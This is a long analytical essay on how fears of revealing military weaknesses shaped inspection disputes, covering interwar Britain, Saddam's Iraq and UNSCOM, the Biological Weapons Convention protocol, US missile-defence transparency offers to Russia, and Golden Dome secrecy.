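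None of this had prevented limits on warships. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without providing for inspection. Battleships took years to build, in yards that spies and journalists could watch. The Admiralty told the cabinet that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for numbers of ships and sizes of guns. A navy could get away with building a ship slightly over the limit, but not far over it. Air and land forces were harder to watch, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Besides, a treaty that counts hulls doesn't cover the shells and fuel that supply them, so Britain could let the world see its fleet without revealing how long the fleet could fight.

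The papers are good evidence that Britain refused inspections because they would have shown weakness, since ministers were talking to each other and had no foreign audience to mislead. The Admiralty was competing for money, which gave it a motive to describe the stocks as low, but that is a reason to doubt the size of the shortage rather than the fear of exposing it. American officials also thought that the United States would give away more information to inspectors than it gained, and worried in particular about what Japan would learn of the defences of the Philippines.

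Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that British resistance to inspection wrecked the attempts at general disarmament, is harder to accept. Germany was demanding equal rights to arm and France would not disarm without firmer guarantees, and mutual inspections between Britain and Germany would not have settled those disputes. Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933, four months after the committee met.

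### What Iraq was protecting

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would block Iraq's oil exports until it did. The Council set up a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency.

At first Iraq kept inspectors out because it had weapons to hide. Duelfer (2010), a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, recalls that within weeks Baghdad was denying access to places known to contain weapons materials. In July 1991, after the inspections proved more thorough than Saddam had expected, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. One of Saddam's advisers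 later said the harm the decision did to Iraq was comparable to that of the invasion of Kuwait.

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Afraid of what he would reveal, the Iraqi government moved boxes of hidden weapons documents to his chicken farm, led UN officials to them, and admitted that its biological programme had been larger than it had declared. A CIA review, which PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes, found that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995. But the inspectors had just learned that people at the top of the government had deceived them for four years, so they began looking for documents rather than weapons, in the offices of the people who had organised the deception.

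Those offices also kept Saddam alive. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or the security services around him.

| Place | What inspectors needed to check | What else they could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential palaces | Whether the compounds, some of them very large, hid weapons work or records | Where Saddam lived, and how his guards protected him |
| Special Security Organization | Whether the agency that had hidden the weapons programmes had stopped | How the same agency guarded Saddam, and who worked for it |
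| Air force headquarters, July 1998 | How many chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran, and so how many might be left | When and how Iraq had delivered them, which Iran might use in a lawsuit |

Saddam reportedly had more than 50 palaces, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, and American officials suspected that some of them held weapons documents. Before the UN teams arrived, the Special Security Organization hid orders from Saddam, contingency war plans, staff lists and papers about his family. In late 1998 Saddam refused inspectors entry to a headquarters of the ruling Ba'th party. A former official said he did so because he believed the inspectors could pinpoint his location and enable American aircraft to bomb him.

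Saddam's fear was reasonable. MERIP's *Clipped Wings, Sharp Claws* (1999) describes Washington pursuing a "palace coup" that would remove Saddam and leave the state intact. A 2001 State Department memo, published by the National Security Archive, sets out the Clinton administration's policy of supporting regime change with money and weapons for opposition groups. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. When UNSCOM left in December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the organisations that guarded Saddam.

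UNSCOM and Iraq tried managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, measure and keep. A 1996 agreement allowed only four inspectors to enter a sensitive site at first, and in February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. Neither arrangement lasted. Limiting the size of a team does little to reassure a host who believes that one of its members works for the CIA.

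### How Washington read the refusals

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security, but their view did not prevail. By 2002 the intelligence agencies' belief in continuing weapons programmes was based almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had concealed things so well in the past that a lack of evidence seemed normal.

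The more likely an innocent Iraq was to refuse inspections, the less a refusal showed that it was hiding weapons. In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 70 percent belief that Iraq is hiding weapons and thinks a guilty government would close the palaces 95 percent of the time. If the analyst assumes an innocent government would close them only 20 percent of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to about 92 percent. An analyst who knows about the coup plots might replace that 20 percent with 90, and a refusal would then raise the estimate only to 71 percent. The officials who drew the strongest conclusions were in effect assuming that an innocent Iraq would rarely refuse, while their own government was giving Saddam reasons to refuse even if he had no weapons to hide.

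Saddam misread the CIA too. Aides said he was convinced that the agency knew he had no illicit weapons, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he believed that, he had reason to think Washington would learn nothing new about weapons from inspecting his palaces, but could learn a good deal about how to kill him.

### Coups or Iran?

But the best-known explanation of Saddam's conduct is that he wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to believe that he might still have chemical or biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reached this conclusion. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer, who led the group, testified that Iraq had deliberately maintained this ambiguity, mainly to deter Iran.

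Several pieces of evidence support this explanation. *The Quartet*, an annex to the group's report, found that Saddam's four most senior lieutenants all put security against Iran first and believed that such weapons had saved Iraq in the earlier war. Saddam compared the effect of inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable even a strong arm, and explained that knowing an opponent's weak points is itself a weapon. In December 2002 he surprised his generals by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons, which suggests that his earlier hints had fooled even them. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a Yale student journal, finds support for the Iran explanation in the FBI's interrogations of Saddam.

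Coe and Vaynman reject the Iran theory, relying on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who they say found no evidence for it and a great deal against it. "No evidence" seems too strong, given what Saddam and his lieutenants said in captivity. But the Survey Group's investigators warned that detainees often played down their own part and blamed people who could not answer back. The evidence for the coup explanation includes recordings that Saddam made of his own meetings in the 1990s, long before he had any reason to explain himself to Americans. On the tapes, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime's internal security.

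The pattern of obstruction also fits a fear of coups better than a bluff aimed at Iran. Iraq let inspectors monitor nearly 200 sites with possible uses in a biological programme, and fought hardest over palaces and bodyguards. A leader who wanted to keep Iran uncertain could have blocked factories and laboratories, where people would expect to find weapons. Iraq also said publicly that it had disarmed, which would be odd if it were bluffing. Iraqi leaders called Iran their main enemy, but between 1998 and 2003 they thought the immediate risk of an Iranian attack was low.

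The two motives can coexist, but they explain only part of what Iraq concealed. Fear of coups explains which inspections Iraq refused after 1995. The wish to keep Iran guessing may explain why Saddam never gave a full public accounting, which might have settled the matter. Neither motive explains Iraq's conduct before 1995, when it was hiding weapons programmes, or its handling of the air force document, which officials feared would lead to compensation claims. Iraq also hid evidence of illegal purchases of conventional arms from firms in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia.

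Saddam also doubted that openness would gain him anything. He used to ask his ministers whether they preferred sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state must believe it will be rewarded for complying before it accepts the drawbacks of transparency, and American calls for Saddam's overthrow made that hard to believe.

When invasion became likely, Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors. In December 2002 he told the Republican Guard, his best troops, to show them even battle plans if asked. A new UN inspection body carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, but the Americans and their allies invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the transparency-security trade-off, Iraq could have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. The invasion after months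 of inspections is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because Washington had already seen years of refusals and four months of access did little to change what it believed.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. It allows protective work, known as biodefence, which includes making vaccines and detectors and often means growing the organisms an attacker would use. The Soviet Union's vast secret weapons programme, which breached the convention, and the discovery of Iraq's programme both gave states reason to want checks.

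Talks on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. States would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some other facilities, such as vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared sites, and a state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation.

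On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with further changes. He argued that it would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, but would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

An inspection of a biodefence laboratory might reveal which agents an army cannot protect against. Suppose there are ten plausible agents and the army has vaccines against six. An attacker choosing at random would pick an agent covered by a vaccine six times in ten, but one who had seen the vaccine programme would choose from the other four. Because a new vaccine can take ten years to develop, the defender could not quickly protect against those four. Companies risked losing trade secrets, since a swab from a fermentation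 tank could pick up a microbe that had taken years to breed. The United States had the world's largest drug industry and so had more of these secrets to lose than any other country.

The protocol's supporters, who included most of America's European allies, replied that the draft already addressed this concern. Inspectors on a routine visit would give notice, and the host would decide what they saw. Chemical companies had undergone international inspections under a similar treaty since 1997 without losing their trade secrets. Britain and other countries had run practice visits to biological plants and concluded that managed access could protect confidential information. The United States also already published much about its biodefence work.

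The American objections that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive to be safe could both be true. A government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it off the declaration, so random visits to declared sites would miss it, while honest governments would open their real laboratories to foreign inspectors. A small weapons plant can also pass for a vaccine plant, so even a close inspection may be inconclusive. The supporters' best answer was that declarations and visits would make cheating more laborious, and that an undeclared laboratory would be suspicious in itself if found. This is a reasonable case for modest benefits, but it justified the protocol only if the drawbacks were modest too. For routine visits, they probably were. An investigation on suspicion would have been more intrusive, but states would rarely have faced one.

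In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported on several secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do it. It was also planning to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials called all of this defensive. But the convention's exception for protective work covers germs and toxins, not the devices that deliver them, and some arms-control specialists thought the bomblet violated the treaty.

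So Washington may have been protecting itself from embarrassment, or from an accusation of cheating, rather than hiding holes in its defences. The anthrax project shows why outsiders struggle to tell which. If the vaccine failed against the new strain, that would be a vulnerability in the strictest sense, and any government would keep it secret. But a rival that learned only of the project would see the United States making a more dangerous form of anthrax. Inspectors who saw everything might learn the vaccine's weaknesses and be no more confident in American intentions. There are no published cabinet minutes, as there are for Britain, to show which concern weighed more.

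The protocol also faced other opposition. American drug companies lobbied against random visits. Iran, China, Pakistan and others wanted the treaty to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which the United States refused to give up. The new Bush administration distrusted multilateral treaties and had rejected the Kyoto climate agreement a few months earlier. Some of the governments that publicly regretted the American decision may have been glad not to have to make it themselves. Fear for biodefence secrets was a plausible objection, but it was probably not enough on its own to defeat the draft. An administration that wanted the agreement could have negotiated tighter limits on visits instead of rejecting it.

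In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference broke up without a result. For the next two decades member states met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they returned to the subject by setting up a new working group with compliance and verification on its agenda. In December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package that would have created bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, which are easier subjects than inspection. It also missed its preferred deadline of the end of 2025, though its mandate lets it continue until the next review conference, due by 2027.

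The American position has shifted, at least in tone. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would develop an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data the system would examine, or whether American biodefence laboratories would have to supply any.

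## What the United States offered to show Russia about its missile defences

Britain, Iraq and the United States each refused inspectors access to something, but the United States invited Russia to examine its missile defences. Between 1997 and 2022 it offered Russia yearly technical data, the chance to observe interceptor tests and measure an interceptor's flight with Russian radars, and a way to check what its launchers in Europe contained. Russia accepted some of the smaller offers but refused the one that would have revealed the most about how the interceptors performed.

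### Information in place of limits

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range nuclear missiles, so that neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defences. From 1974 each could keep one defended site, around its capital or a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors. The treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, but it barred both sides from giving those defences the ability to stop long-range ones.

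The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty didn't define exactly how to distinguish defences against long-range missiles from defences against shorter-range ones. This started to matter after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States took a greater interest in defences against such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the United States first proposed to count an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had shown in practice that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second (long-range missiles reach at least 7). Russia replied that an interceptor might be able to do more than anyone had tested, and wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors themselves to 3 km per second.

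The two sides reached a compromise in September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), interceptors slower than 3 km/s were legal if they were tested only against targets slower than 5 km/s with a range of no more than 3,500 km. Faster interceptors faced the same limits on targets and could not be based in space, but otherwise each state would judge for itself whether they complied. The United States had refused to cap the speed, number or location of its interceptors, and offered Russia assurances and information instead.

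The *Agreement on Confidence-Building Measures Related to Systems to Counter Ballistic Missiles* (1997), which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also signed, set out what each state would disclose. It covered two American systems then under development, THAAD and Navy Theater-Wide, and the Soviet-designed S-300V.

| Subject | What each state would disclose | What it could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The location of test ranges, and ten days' notice of any interceptor launch against a ballistic target, with the type of interceptor and both launch points | Whether the interceptor hit |
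| Numbers | Launchers in a battalion or on a ship, interceptors on a full launcher and, for systems still in testing, how many systems it planned to own | The stock of interceptors, and where it had deployed them |
| Interceptors | Length, diameter, number of stages, type of fuel, and the maximum velocity demonstrated in launches | How fast they could go if pushed, and how they found their targets |
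| Radars | Frequency band, and an upper bound on "potential" | The true potential |
| Purpose | A general concept of operation, and an assessment of the missile threat facing the state | Anything beyond the "form and scope" that the parties agreed on later |

A radar's potential is its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. For example, a radar that emits 40,000 watts from an antenna of 10 square metres has a potential of 400,000, and its owner could truthfully declare that its potential did not exceed 600,000. This would tell a rival the upper limit of the radar's capability, but an attacker would still have to guess how far below that limit it was.

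The highest speed an interceptor has reached in a launch is only a lower bound on its top speed, because the missile may be able to fly faster. The agreement therefore gave Russia an upper bound for the radars but not for the interceptors, although Russia had argued throughout the talks that an interceptor's demonstrated performance was a poor guide to its capability.

Other parts were voluntary or vague. A state could invite the others to a demonstration or test, on terms settled each time. Each state would assure the others that it would not deploy its systems in numbers and places that posed "a realistic threat" to their nuclear forces, but nobody defined that phrase. A 1995 outline had included yearly notices of where the defences were routinely deployed, but the final text left these out.

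Under a companion document, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Joint Statement on the Annual Exchange of Information* (1997), each state would declare every year whether it planned to develop land-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s. All of them declared in 1997 that they had no such plans. They could change their minds at any time, but would then have to report and discuss the change, which would have given Russia some warning. Critics in Congress feared that the United States would hold back its programmes to avoid that discussion.

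The states also promised not to release one another's data to the public without consent. The clause doesn't mention passing data to another government, the danger American opponents of disclosure later stressed. The United States would also have given its figures to four countries at once.

The agreement never took effect. It could enter into force only with the two statements on interceptor speeds, which were tied to a memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Under pressure from Congress, the Clinton administration promised to submit the package to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty on cutting nuclear warheads. The parliament did so in April 2000. By then the administration was trying to renegotiate the ABM Treaty, and some in Congress wanted to abandon it. Clinton left office without submitting the package, and George W. Bush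 withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

### What an interceptor's speed gives away

An interceptor accelerates until its motor burns out and then coasts towards its target. Its speed at that moment, the velocity at burnout, largely determines how far it can get in the few minutes available. In 300 seconds it covers 900 km at 3 km/s and 1,350 km at 4.5 km/s, so the faster interceptor can defend an area 2.25 times as large. (Real interceptors cover less ground, since they need time to accelerate and have to climb against gravity.)

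A Russian planner would use the interceptor's speed to work out whether it can catch Russian missiles. Suppose a missile on its way to the United States comes within 1,100 km of an interceptor base in Poland, and the interceptor has 300 seconds to reach it. An interceptor travelling at 3 km/s would fall 200 km short, but one travelling at 4.5 km/s would arrive in time.

An Iranian planner could use the same number to choose a launch site. Suppose missiles from one site pass 1,000 km from the base and those from another pass 1,400 km away. Both routes are safe from the slower interceptor, but only the second is safe from the faster one.

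The interceptor's speed also shows how many shots the defender has at each warhead. If the meeting point is 900 km away, an interceptor needs 300 seconds to reach it at 3 km/s and 200 seconds at 4.5 km/s. A defender with 450 seconds could fire the faster interceptor, see it miss, and fire another over roughly the same distance. The slower one allows only one shot. If each shot hits half the time, an attacker needs an average of two missiles to get one warhead through against the slower interceptor and four against the faster one.

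Committees of the American and Russian academies of sciences used real bases to calculate how fast an interceptor would have to be to reach a Russian missile. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) concludes that an interceptor at Redzikowo in Poland would need a burnout velocity above 5.5 km/s to reach a missile flying from Vypolzovo, north-west of Moscow, to Washington. An American study from 2012 had put the limit at 5.0 km/s for interceptors anywhere in Europe, and included missiles from Russian submarines. The Standard Missile-3, which the United States chose for Europe, is probably slower than either limit. Analysts often assume 4.5 km/s for its most capable version, the Block IIA, but the United States has never formally released the figure.

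On these numbers, Russia needs only proof that the speed is below 5 km/s, not the exact figure. Declaring an upper bound, as the 1997 agreement did for radars, could reassure Russia but would hide very little from an attacker. Iran's planner would assume a reach of 1,500 km instead of 1,350 km and choose a route outside it. A much higher bound would hide more, but it would no longer reassure Russia.

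How useful the official figure would be also depends on how accurate the public estimates are. If 4.5 km/s is about right, an attacker can already plan with it, and the official figure would mainly remove the need to allow for error. Russian planners could likewise have already used the estimate to work out that the SM-3 was too slow to threaten their missiles from Poland. Releasing the number would then have been less dangerous than its opponents feared and less reassuring to Russia than its supporters hoped.

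### Watching the tests

The first plan for interceptors in Europe gave Russia a technical reason to worry. The Bush administration wanted to put ten large interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop any long-range missiles that Iran might build. The interceptors would have reached 5.5 to 6.0 km/s at burnout, fast enough in theory to reach a Russian missile, but ten interceptors could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

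In October 2007 the United States offered to let Russia monitor both sites by technical means, to post Russian liaison officers at American sites, and to discuss any major change to the interceptors or the radar with Moscow beforehand. The National Academy of Sciences lists these offers in its chronology of the talks, along with the two presidents' joint declaration at Sochi in April 2008. In the declaration, Russia repeated its opposition to the sites but said that the American measures would be "important and useful in assuaging Russian concerns" if the two sides agreed on them and carried them out. Russia and Georgia went to war that August, and work on cooperation stopped.

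During these years Russians also attended two interceptor tests. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops American interceptors, needed special permission to disclose classified information to them, and requested that permission three times between 2007 and 2011. *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017) quotes the agency's director, Vice Admiral James Syring, as saying that it hosted Russians in 2007 and 2010, giving them information only under controlled conditions, but didn't invite them to the third test, in August 2011. Such visits pose little risk, but they also prove little because visitors see and hear only what their hosts choose.

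In 2009 the Obama administration replaced Bush's plan with one based on the SM-3. It would begin with interceptors on ships, add land sites in Romania in 2015 and Poland in 2018, and finish around 2020 with a faster version, the SM-3 IIB, which was supposed to have some ability to stop long-range missiles.

The agency made a bolder offer in October 2011. Its director, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, invited Russia to measure SM-3 flight tests with its own radars and other sensors (*Russia Invited to Size Up U.S. Missiles*, The Moscow Times, 2011). Russia would receive no classified performance data, but it could measure the interceptor's speed, altitude and distance, and so find out the velocity at burnout that the United States refused to state. This would have avoided the main weakness of the earlier visits, since Russian officers would have been relying on Russian instruments.

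The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, replied that Russia was being asked to monitor a plan it saw as a risk to its deterrent. He wanted the two sides to design together a system guaranteed to point outwards from Europe, and only then invite each other to monitor it.

Washington repeated the invitation in March 2012. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's envoy on missile defence, said that Russian observers would operate in international waters and that the United States would tell them when it was launching the target, SpaceNews reported. Sailors and pilots routinely receive the same notice. The United States would not hand over telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during flight, or its "hit-to-kill" technology, with which an interceptor destroys a warhead by ramming it. A ship's radar can measure an interceptor's speed, but it can't record the data that the interceptor's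 own sensor collects as it closes in. Those data would be very useful to anyone designing decoys.

In The Moscow Times' *Russia Won't Accept Invitation to Observe U.S. Missile Test*, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov asked how attending the test would ease Russia's concerns. He said Russia wanted to be able to evaluate independently what was going on, and that seeing an event once was not the issue. Russia lost little by refusing, because it could presumably have sent a ship to the same waters without an invitation. Attending would also have made it harder for Russia to keep saying that Washington was ignoring its objections.

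### What Moscow wanted instead

Moscow wanted a legally binding guarantee that the interceptors would not be used against its missiles, backed by what it called "military-technical criteria". According to the Arms Control Association's *NATO to Declare Missile System Ready*, Tauscher described the guarantee as a piece of paper that Russia could point to when an American ship entered certain waters or an interceptor reached a certain speed. She offered a political statement that the defences were not directed at Russia, but refused to limit their capabilities, their numbers or where the ships could go.

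The Americans had practical reasons to refuse limits. The ships that carry SM-3s also do many other jobs, so restricting where they could sail would have restricted the navy as a whole. Iran's missiles were improving, and a limit that was harmless in 2012 might have been too tight ten years later. American officials also thought the planned system was physically unable to catch Russian long-range missiles. Tauscher said it could only "chase the tail" of one.

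Russia's argument was mostly about what the United States might deploy later. An American promise in 2012 would not stop a later president from buying more interceptors or faster ones, and O'Reilly said that each of four American warships due to be based in Spain could carry more than 100. Physics Today's *US and NATO want Russia to host key parts of missile defense* (2011) describes an analysis by the physicists Theodore Postol and Yousaf Butt. They agreed that the SM-3s of the day were too slow to catch Russian missiles, unless an interceptor happened to be beneath a warhead's path. But they thought the faster versions due from 2018 could give Russia legitimate cause for concern, and that even a defence Russia could defeat might worry its more cautious planners.

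A later test gave the Russian view some support. In November 2020 a destroyer near Hawaii used an SM-3 Block IIA to destroy a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *U.S. conducts successful SM-3 Block IIA intercept test against ICBM target* (2020). This is consistent with the calculation about Poland, because an interceptor can hit a missile more easily from near its destination than by chasing it from the side. But the test also shows why data from 2011 or 2012 would soon have been out of date, because Russia would have learned the speed of an older version of the interceptor and nothing about where American ships would be in 2020.

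In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts monitoring so that its rival can check that it is keeping to a limit. Washington offered Russia monitoring without a limit. Russia could have confirmed that the interceptors were too slow to threaten it, but could not have claimed a breach if the United States later made them faster. A limit without monitoring would also have been weak, because Russia would have had to trust Washington about the interceptors' speed.

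### The fight in Congress

Even the limited American offers were controversial at home. In November, The Washington Times (2011) reported that Tauscher had discussed giving Russia the SM-3's velocity at burnout. The administration denied proposing this, but Michael Turner, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw missile defence, promised to resist any such compromise.

The following March the Pentagon said that it had made no decision on the figure and was not ruling it out. Wolf (2012), in *US may share secret data with Russia*, cites a warning from Riki Ellison, the head of a group that campaigns for missile defence, that the velocity and certain other technical data would help Moscow develop ways to defeat the system and that Moscow could pass the information to others. Sharing it with others was the more serious danger, because Iran, the country the interceptors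 were meant to stop, had more use for the figure than Russia did.

Some of the opposition had little to do with technical secrets. Buck McKeon, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, opposed any guarantees to Russia because it had fired missiles at civilians in Chechnya and Georgia. Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, hoped that Russian and American cooperation might persuade Iran to give up long-range missiles. Barack Obama made compromise harder in late March, when a live microphone picked him up telling the outgoing Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, that he would have "more flexibility" after the November election. Republicans took this as a sign that he meant to make concessions once he no longer faced re-election.

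The argument resumed in May 2013, when Syring told a House subcommittee that he had discussed declassifying data, including the interceptors' speed, with senior defence officials, as RFE/RL reported. Supporters thought declassification might lead to a breakthrough on nuclear arms reductions. The next day, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Ballistic Missile Defense Policies and Programs* (2013), he told senators that the Pentagon's policy office had once asked him to rule on a piece of information about a missile, and that he had decided to keep it classified. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defence, added that the United States would not agree to any limits on the performance or location of its defences.

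### Could any data have persuaded Moscow?

Trachtenberg argues that Moscow doesn't want stability as Washington defines it, which would explain why the offers failed. On this view, Russia knew that the interceptors could not stop its missiles, and objected because it wanted a say in NATO's plans or a grievance to bargain with.

In 2012 the Institute for US and Canadian Studies in Moscow concluded that the United States neither had nor would soon have a defence able to stop a Russian retaliatory strike. If Russian researchers could say so publicly, the government probably had enough technical data. In March 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the SM-3 IIB, the version of the SM-3 interceptor with the most obvious potential against Russian missiles. Two months later Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, threatened that Russia would leave the New START treaty if American missile defence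 plans continued.

But the cancellation is an imperfect test, because it was not a concession to Russia. Creedon blamed it on delays and budget cuts. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Missile Defense Programs* (2014), Syring testified that the speed the missile needed had proved too difficult, expensive and slow to achieve. A later administration with more money could revive the programme, and Washington was still refusing to promise that this would not happen.

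Russian officials also said several times that openness could help. The clearest example is the Sochi declaration. At the time, the United States was offering continuous monitoring of fixed sites, which would let Russia learn more about future changes than a single test could. In 2013 Obama reportedly proposed a legally binding agreement on making each side's missile defences transparent to the other. That June Vladimir Putin said disagreements remained, but agreed that both sides should be more open. In October he dissolved the Russian working group on missile defence cooperation with NATO. Talks with the United States continued until December. The Pentagon suspended military contacts after Russia took Crimea the following March.

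The United States never officially disclosed the interceptors' velocity, so the effect of doing so is unknown. Disclosure probably would not have settled the dispute by itself, since Russia turned down a chance to measure the velocity and its main demands concerned interceptors that did not yet exist. A binding speed limit, which Russian sensors could check at each test, would have been a much better way to find out whether Moscow wanted reassurance, but neither the administration nor Congress would have accepted one.

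### What the law now forbids

Congress has since put restrictions on disclosure into permanent law. Section 5551 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions relating to missile defense information and systems*, bars the Defense Department from spending money to give Russia or China hit-to-kill technology, telemetry, or any other classified or controlled information about missile defence. As of August 2025, it also barred the department from integrating either country's missile defences into its own.

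The law separately bans giving Russia the velocity at burnout of American interceptors and their targets. Under its wording, officials could not avoid the ban by declassifying the figure first, as some had considered doing in 2013. The ban also covers information "relating to" the velocity, which probably rules out an official statement to Russia that it is below 5 km/s.

The law doesn't specify whether inviting a rival to measure an interceptor with the rival's own radar would count as providing the information. In any case, the law can't prevent a Russian ship in international waters from measuring one uninvited.

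An earlier version of the law applied only to Russia. Congress added China in December 2024, although Syring had testified in 2016 that the Missile Defense Agency had never sought permission to release anything to China. If China's fears about Golden Dome ever lead to talks, American officials will now need a new law before they can discuss how fast its interceptors fly.

The law makes an exception for early warning of ballistic missiles. Both sides gain from this warning because a government that can see no attack is under way is less likely to launch its own missiles by mistake. Warning data also reveal less about a defence than telemetry does, since they describe launched missiles rather than the interceptors that might stop them. They can still reveal something about the sensors. If the United States reported every large launch but missed some small ones, a careful reader could estimate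 the smallest missile that its satellites detect.

### Checking the launchers in Romania and Poland

The most recent offer addressed a different fear, that a defensive site might hide offensive weapons. Aegis Ashore, the land-based version of the US Navy's missile defence system, has sites in Romania and Poland. American warships use the same type of launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at land targets, and Russia has claimed that the sites could fire them at Russia.

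In December 2021, with its troops massing near Ukraine, Russia sent the United States and NATO a set of security demands. The United States replied on 26 January 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022), it was prepared to discuss ways to confirm that there were no Tomahawk missiles at the two Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland, if Russia gave similar access to two missile bases that the United States would choose. PISM's *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022) reports that the reply was confidential, but that a Spanish newspaper published it a week later and the Pentagon confirmed it was genuine. In the text, quoted by The Independent, the United States said it would first have to consult its allies, particularly Romania and Poland.

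Showing Russia whether a certain weapon was present was safer than disclosing the interceptors' velocity at burnout, because it would reveal little about how well they work. But inspectors who opened every launch tube would also learn how many interceptors were loaded, which would help an attacker.

Checking a random sample of tubes would reveal less. Suppose a site has 24 tubes, three of which contain Tomahawks, and inspectors may open eight. They would find at least one Tomahawk about 72 percent of the time. A second visit, with a fresh sample, would raise the chance to about 92 percent if nobody had moved the missiles. The inspectors would have to keep returning, because the contents of the tubes could change after each visit.

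American law already allowed such visits, with conditions. Under an act signed on 27 December 2021, a month before the offer, the defence secretary must certify to Congress that a Russian or Chinese tour of certain missile defence sites, including Aegis Ashore, is in the national interest. The secretary must also certify that the visitors will receive no technical data about the site. The tour cannot take place until 45 days after the certification. If the secretary had certified a tour on the day of the American reply, it could have taken place in mid-March at the earliest.

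The Kremlin's spokesman declined to comment on the leaked reply. Washington had rejected Russia's main demands, including an end to NATO's expansion. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, before the two governments had arranged any visits.

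## Secrecy about Golden Dome and interceptor stocks

The offers to Russia concerned interceptors that the United States had already built or designed. Golden Dome is a much larger project, and the Pentagon has kept the plans for it from most of Congress as well as from Moscow and Beijing. The Pentagon also keeps secret how many interceptors the United States has left after the fighting with Iran in 2025 and 2026, although outside analysts have estimated the number from published budgets.

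### What the Pentagon has withheld

President Trump ordered work on the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. In May he announced that his administration had selected an architecture, the plan for which sensors and interceptors to build, how many of each, and where to put them. He promised that the shield would be ready within three years, cost $175 billion, and stop "close to 100 percent" of ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. It would add tracking satellites and orbiting interceptors to the existing homeland defence, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and can handle only a small attack from a country like North Korea.

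Officials then released very little information. That August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, forbade officials to discuss Golden Dome at a large missile-defence conference in Huntsville, Alabama, according to Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?*. Journalists could not attend a separate meeting there between the Missile Defense Agency and industry. Officials also would not reveal what fraction of incoming missiles they meant to intercept. In December the Pentagon still would not say how many interceptors it planned or whether they would be at sea, on land or in space. Governments had released such outlines of earlier missile defences since at least the Reagan years, as Roll Call's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes* points out.

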